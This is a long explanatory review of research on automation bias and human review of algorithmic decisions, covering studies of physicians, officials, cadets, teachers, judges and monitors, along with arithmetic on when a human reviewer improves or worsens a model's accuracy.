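Based on the study's design, these averages appear to include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores on those cases, the unadjusted gap on the other three would be about 23 points, twice the reported gap. Newer models now outperform ChatGPT-4o, but the result depends more on how convincing the planted errors were than on the model's ability.

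The trial had no group without AI advice, so it shows how much worse physicians did with faulty advice than with sound advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. It also had no physicians without AI training, so Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that training did not prevent the effect in this group but may still have reduced it. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested an added safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

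Clinical experience seems to help more clearly, though not enough. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Those with more clinical training were much less, though still somewhat, swayed by its wrong explanations. The more experienced pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave the AI less weight. This helps only when the AI is wrong, and the paper notes that experts may underuse good advice for the same reason.

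A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are following a wrong recommendation. The pathologists were more confident with AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they were surer of their assisted answer. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that participants were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and that their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy.

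### Learning from how patients fare

Working doctors also see which patients recover, and over time this could show them that a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether this happens in two experiments with 223 self-described physicians recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform.

Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to a new drug, labeling half "highly sensitive" and half "lowly sensitive". The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

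At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 people) | Experiment 2 (118 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
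| Gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, participants withheld a useful drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and believed it worked.

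Participants saw less of the evidence because of their own choices. In the first experiment, the average participant treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and so saw what happened without the drug in only about three. But participants could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at about the same rate. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and roughly 13 of those would have recovered, which was a strong hint that people got better without the drug.

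It was reasonable for participants to trust the labels at the start, since they had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Their mistake was changing their minds so little after 60 results. Participants' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they treated patients in the first experiment, the only one that measured those attitudes.

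The experiments can't show that the AI was the cause, because no group received the same labels from a human colleague. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. In an experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice. The source still matters in a hospital, because one faulty model can give the same bad advice to every doctor who uses it.

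### From test cases to patients

In most of these tests, the software makes far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate. The studies also compare clinicians against different baselines, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | AI outputs that were wrong | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Same radiologists when the AI was right | Very experienced readers: 82.3% correct when the AI was right, 45.5% when wrong |
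| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 3 of 6 | Another group with sound advice | Score of 73.3%, against 84.9% |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Same readers without AI | Sensitivity on cancers the AI missed: 71% without AI, 39% with it |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Well off on about half of 20 images | Same experts without AI | Negative consultations in 7% of all estimates |
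| Yi and colleagues | 5 of 100 | Same clinicians without AI | Correct answers given up against the AI in 1% of all diagnoses |

Rarer errors would do less harm in total. If screening software missed one cancer in ten, a loss of 32 percentage points on those cancers would lower a reader's overall sensitivity by about three points. Better detection of the other nine could more than make up for that. But each error might be more likely to mislead a reader, because people check a system less carefully when it is usually right. A test in which half the advice is bad may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

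Real errors may also come in clusters. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Experiments that scatter a few errors among good suggestions don't reproduce this situation. Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

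The participants also knew that their answers could not harm a patient or get them sued, which may have made them less careful than they are at work. They had fewer ways to catch a mistake. The pathologists had no clinical history, and the participants treating the invented disease could not order a test or ask a colleague. Clinicians could therefore follow wrong recommendations more or less often in a clinic than they did in tests with one image and one suggestion on a screen.

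Few studies follow what happens to patients. The main exception among the studies Sánchez reviews is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two people. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If readers had been overlooking many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for AI-supported screening being no worse than standard reading.

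MASAI is much stronger evidence about patients than any of the experiments with planted errors, but it covers only one country's programme and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results are also totals, so the cancers that AI helped readers find can outweigh those it led them to miss. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits rather than harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm is not evidence that a system is safe.

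## Do officials, soldiers and teachers defer to algorithms in the same way?

Most people who check AI decisions are not clinicians. Experiments on other groups have produced conflicting results about how readily they defer, partly because researchers measure two different things. Some measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong. Others measure whether people follow a machine more than they would follow a person who gave the same advice. A group can often follow bad advice from a machine but be just as likely to follow it from a person.

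### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people trust algorithms more than human experts. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In two experiments, the algorithm's prediction did not sway more participants than the human expert's did.

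The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is *selective adherence*, or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

An example with invented numbers shows how the design separates the two biases. Suppose 40% of participants accept a poor prediction about a majority teacher and 55% accept the same prediction about a minority teacher, whether it comes from the algorithm or the expert. There is then no sign of special deference to machines, because participants accept predictions from both sources equally often. The 15-point gap between the two teachers is selective adherence. A researcher who tested only algorithmic advice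 about minority teachers would have seen 55% of people accept a doubtful prediction, and might have attributed that to deference to machines.

The participants in these two experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. They ran that experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from citizens, and these experiments cannot show how officials would have behaved without the scandal.

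*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a similar pattern in an experiment on risk scores for criminal defendants, where people followed a prediction of high risk more readily if the defendant was black. A benefits office could easily miss this kind of bias, because a caseworker who accepts wrong flags against one group and overturns them for another may still agree with the software at a normal rate overall.

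Other researchers have found that people do favour machines. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants followed an algorithm's recommendations more closely than a human's, although the recommendations were almost always identical and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate. When they had to hand the decision over completely, 66% chose the algorithm over another person. The Dutch participants may have differed because the evidence in front of them contradicted the prediction, giving them reason to doubt either source.

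### Cadets and civilians

Research on military decisions has mostly studied the first question, how often people follow wrong advice. It builds on a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In a simple military task, participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. That advice was randomly right or wrong.

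People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. But the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures measure how willing people were to take advice, not how often it misled them. Also, only 25 participants reached the top of the scale by answering both questions about AI fully correctly.

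Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
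|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

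The cadets appear to have been harder to mislead than the civilians, but the finding that they rejected good advice just as often is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 45% of rounds, which makes roughly 1,580, almost exactly the number in the table. Participants who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the two groups' rates are nearly equal because the AI was right about half the time and few people in either group had reason to switch, and the rates reveal little about under-reliance.

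The gap in following wrong advice is more reliable, and may even understate the real difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. Because there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, which was probably true of the cadets more often. But someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the civilians' switching may have been a sensible response to being unsure.

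The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may have helped. But the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The gap also remained after Kahn and colleagues accounted for knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores, and none of these significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning about AI protects people from following wrong advice.

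The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice, whether an AI or a person, was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. It had no bearing on whether the advice was right in the experiment, but it would be reasonable to consider in a real command post.

### Harsh and lenient marks

For teachers, the label "AI" made a difference in only one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's exercise with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. Half the teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the other half saw one, which deserved 2. The experimenters randomly attributed the mark of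 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| | Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" | Average distance from it, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient error | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh marking error uncorrected when they believed an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22% after adjustment, compared with 14% in the unadjusted averages. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient errors, but that estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. An analysis of both cases together did find that the label mattered more when the error was harsh.

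Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with the label. When teachers thought a colleague had made the three-point error, their own marks were still on average 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. Some may have departed from the arithmetic on purpose, since teachers commented afterwards that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life. But the averages also fit the tendency, seen in the medical experiments, to follow any advice.

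Goulas and colleagues think that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, beliefs about the marker's ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the marker only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it because it seemed more competent.

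The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the hope that staff who are comfortable with technology will make the best checkers. In the benefits office, the equivalent of a harsh mark is a wrong refusal. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will be more reluctant to overturn a wrong refusal from software than one from a colleague.

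### When disagreeing takes more work

In many jobs it takes one click to accept the machine's output and several minutes to replace it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this difference in effort affects people's answers. The researchers prepared a set of greenhouse gas figures, presented them as figures an AI had copied from company reports, and paid 2,784 people in the United States to check them. Each participant compared ten figures with the source tables. The researchers scored the last seven, and four of those figures were wrong.

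Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, so they had both a lower catch rate and a lower false override rate, the share of correct outputs that a person wrongly changes. Overall they were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, and that difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree without making them worse judges overall. It would still do harm wherever missing an error is worse than making a needless correction.

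Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's early accuracy. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how participants treated the remaining seven. The result is surprising because earlier reviews had found that people check less carefully when a system is more accurate. But three figures may be too few for participants to judge how accurate the AI is, and they could check every figure against the table.

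A bonus for accuracy made no difference either. It was only £0.75, and only the top 10% would receive it, so larger rewards might still work. But Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying hard, in which case a bigger bonus would not have helped much.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants, fewer than half, had answered a survey on the subject. Those who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through and were less accurate, although the sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign people an attitude, so this part of the study was not an experiment, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

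The type of error mattered more than any of these influences. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these harder errors they would have missed on their own.

### Expertise, incentives and the ability to check

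Expertise is the most obvious explanation for these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who worked with AI advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts tasks they would not normally do, such as labelling medical articles by topic. When experts did their usual kind of task, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none.

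Ziadeh and Knoche's tally is rough, because their groupings of the nine studies add up to ten and they count results without weighing the size of each study. An experiment with a handful of specialists can easily miss a real bias. The experts also differed from the crowd workers in several ways at once: they knew more, were familiar with the task and had more reason to care about it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the difference to incentives rather than skill.

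The clinical evidence counts against the idea that expertise protects people doing their usual work. The experienced mammogram readers in the previous section were doing theirs, yet with the software they missed many cancers they had found without it. The physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues are a weaker counterexample, because the disease was invented and so their training didn't cover it.

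Part of the explanation might still hold if incentives matter, since no patient depended on the answers in those experiments. But the cadets had little at stake either. They earned a little course credit for completing the survey, however they answered, and still followed wrong advice less often than the public did.

A person's ability to check the particular output seems to explain more. The annotators caught errors they could see by comparing two numbers but missed those that required knowledge of the rules. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, so they had a better answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Mammogram readers likewise coped better with false marks than with missing ones. If so, experts are safer only where their expertise lets them find the mistake.

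The teachers are the clearest exception. They had a list of the correct answers and only had to count them, but on average their marks still fell well short of a full correction. Being able to see an error is evidently not enough if people hesitate to overrule whoever made it. Having to answer to others may reduce that hesitation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure may have increased it. The experiments on cadets, teachers and annotators did not vary accountability, so they can't show whether caseworkers who must explain each refusal to the claimant would check the software more carefully than those who never meet claimants.

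## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions more accurate?

A caseworker who corrects some of a model's mistakes can still increase the benefits office's total number of mistakes, because she will also reverse some correct decisions. The experiments described so far mostly measure how people respond to wrong advice. To know whether a reviewer improves accuracy, the office also needs to know how she responds to correct advice and how often the model is wrong.

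### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the model decides whether to pay or refuse each claim, and a caseworker checks every decision and can reverse it. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the caseworker's catch rate (the share of wrong decisions she reverses), and *f* her false override rate (the share of right decisions she reverses).

She misses a share 1 − c of the model's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). She also reverses a share f of the right decisions, which adds (1 − e)f. So

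error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Without her, the error rate would be e. Review therefore reduces errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f,

which means that she has to correct more decisions than she spoils. Every reversal of a yes-or-no decision does one or the other, so more than half of her reversals must be right.

Take a caseworker who catches 40% of wrong decisions and reverses 2% of right ones, and give her 10,000 claims.

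| | Model wrong on 5% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions she corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Right decisions she reverses | 190 | 198 |
| Wrong after review | 490 | 258 |
| Error rate after review | 4.9% | 2.58% |

With the weaker model, she reduces the number of errors by ten across 10,000 claims. With the better model, she is just as skilled but more than doubles the number of errors, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and slightly more right decisions to reverse. She breaks even when the model is wrong on f ÷ (c + f) of claims, or about 4.8%. To reduce errors with the better model at the same catch rate, she would have to reverse fewer than about one in 250 right decisions.

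In practice the rates also affect one another. If people check an accurate system less carefully, as earlier reviews suggest, the catch rate falls as the model improves. The false override rate may fall too, since a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the system rarely overrides a correct decision. A caseworker who approves everything has a rate of zero for both, so she adds cost and delay without changing accuracy.

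### When some mistakes matter more

An office may reasonably accept more errors in total if the ones it avoids are severe. If each error the caseworker catches would have caused harm A, and each error she introduces causes harm B, review does more good than harm when ecA > (1 − e)fB.

Suppose the better model's 10,000 decisions are all refusals. Its 100 errors are then honest people who lose their income. The caseworker corrects 40 of these errors but adds 198 of her own, which are payments to fraudsters. Her review is worthwhile if refusing an honest claimant is at least five times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. If it is ten times as bad, and each payment to a fraudster counts as one unit of harm, her review reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 798, before counting her salary.

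If the 10,000 decisions were all payments, the same caseworker would stop 40 fraudulent payments but refuse 198 honest people, raising the harm from 100 units to 2,040. An office with these priorities and error rates should have her check refusals but not payments.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

The catch rate measures the caseworker's accuracy on the claims the model gets wrong, which can differ greatly from her overall accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 claims out of 1,000, and she would be wrong on 100 if she decided alone. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will judge about 45 of those 50 claims correctly. But she may have learned the job from the investigators whose past decisions trained the model, and so distrust the same harmless features. If all 50 of the model's mistakes are among her 100, her own judgement will catch none of them, however independently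 she works.

Even when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she and the model disagree on about 140 claims, and she is right on only 45 of them. If she always overrides the model, the office ends up with her 100 errors instead of the model's 50. To improve on the model, she must also be able to tell which disagreements come from the model's errors.

A statistical rule can sometimes combine human and AI judgements better than a person can. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than either alone because their different errors cancelled out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such gains are well documented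 when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. The results are much less consistent when a person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

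Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a measure of the AI alone. Both analyses use Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

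| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually did better with AI help, but on average the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Part of that shortfall may be due to chance, which helps determine whether the person or the AI scores higher in a given experiment.

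For an office that already has a model, the most useful result is how the 2024 figures divide. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
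|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. The formula implies that participants corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes in the bird task. In the hotel review task, they must have changed more than 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and a larger share if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

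These averages cover very different tasks, so they can't predict what will happen in a particular office. The 2026 analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to test older models. If models continue to improve relative to the people checking them, more workplaces will resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

Berger and colleagues think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials in which participants never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure clearly differs from zero. None of the studies randomly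 assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. A caseworker may also get little feedback on the job, since she seldom learns whether a claim she paid was fraudulent.

### Radiologists who trusted themselves too much

Too little trust in a model can cancel its benefits. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that they cover 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four conditions.

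*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that AI predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. Reviewers who do this keep wrong answers that the AI would have corrected, which is a high false override rate in the formula.

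Radiologists in hospitals seem to override AI software less often as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or begun to check them less, and we can't tell which from the rate of disagreement alone.

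The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. This is some reassurance that the growing agreement did no great harm, but a modest rise in missed clots might not noticeably change overall mortality.

### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial. An algorithm makes a recommendation, which the judge can override. The judge's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Comparing raw rates of misconduct doesn't solve this, since a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct even if she chooses them at random.

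Angelova and colleagues avoided both problems in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed how often such defendants missed court or were arrested again. The researchers used those rates to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with those it scored as least risky.

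The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% shares in the version published by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

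Both groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. However, a court could not leave overrides to its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

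A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favour the judge over the algorithm alone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not, but were no more accurate with it. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, meaning bail for people who would not have been rearrested if released without it.

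Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge clearly did better than the score if one considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested. Below that ratio, the data did not show clearly which did better. The judge also did better than Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the recommendations the court received, which also depended on the threshold for bail. In cases where the judge had not seen the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%, according to figures in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. An algorithm can rank people well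 and still make too many harsh recommendations if its threshold is too low. The algorithms, courts and judges also differed, so neither result shows that judges or risk scores are better everywhere.

Some overrides serve goals other than better prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the judges rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion, which would keep an offender out of prison, and 27% of recommendations against it. Stevenson and Doleac found that the judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

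A judge may also accept a prediction and reasonably reject the recommendation. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change it. Bail does nothing for public safety if the person would offend either way, and it may make some defendants more likely to offend. In their randomized trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, judges were much harsher than the score's recommendations. Where the score recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases when they hadn't seen the score and about 72% when they had.

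### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

The formula describes average accuracy over a fixed set of cases, but an office may want a reviewer for particular cases in which she has information that the model lacks, like the caseworker who reads the bank's letter. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, which suggests that other information about the family helped them. But most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information that the algorithm lacked, and they used it badly.

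Review can improve accuracy on unusual cases even when it reduces accuracy overall. Suppose the earlier model, which is wrong on 1% of 10,000 claims, makes 75 of its 100 errors on 500 unusual claims, such as those from people paid in several currencies. The same caseworker would correct 30 of those 75 errors and wrongly change about nine of the 425 correct decisions. On the remaining 9,500 claims, she would correct 10 errors and wrongly change about 190 correct decisions. The office would do better to send her only the unusual claims, provided it can recognise them.

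A new benefit rule or a faulty software update could suddenly raise the model's error rate from 1% to 10%. In a month with 10,000 claims, the caseworker would then reduce the number of errors from 1,000 to 780, but she adds 158 errors in each normal month. If one month a year were bad, the model would have to be wrong on about 46% of that month's claims for her to prevent as many errors as she adds in the other eleven. She would help far more if she noticed the change in the first week and had the authority to get the model switched off.

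## Why do people who only monitor a system miss its failures?

A caseworker who checks every claim can do more harm than good if the model is accurate, so an office may let the software decide while a monitor on the loop watches it run and steps in if necessary. The monitor's attention declines over a long watch, and she is more likely to miss problems that rarely occur. She also checks the system less if it has been steadily reliable. When it does fail, she needs time to understand what is happening before she can act.

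### Long watches and rare events

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people stay attentive on long watches. In his Clock Test, which imitated a radar display, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

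Bainbridge (1983) drew a stronger conclusion from such studies in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A 10% decline is much milder than that, but Mackworth's watchers had double steps to find in every session, while a monitor at work may wait months for a real failure.

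Long waits matter because people miss more of what they seldom see. Wolfe and colleagues described this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the objects they search for when those objects appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

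People who rarely find a target seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up each search sooner, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Giving up early is partly reasonable, because most extra seconds of searching find nothing when targets are rare. If one bag in 300 contains a weapon, a screener who waves every bag through is right 99.7% of the time but misses every weapon.

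Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of common targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also caused more false alarms. In all these experiments, people searched images one at a time. Watching a system for a change over time is a different task, so a monitor's miss rate could be higher or lower.

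### Steady reliability and a second task

How well people monitor a machine also depends on how consistently it has performed. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency about automation affects performance. Their participants had to detect failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures than people whose system varied in reliability.

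When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, and apparently missed them when they had other tasks because their attention was on those tasks. Shifting attention that way is sensible until the system fails, if it has behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

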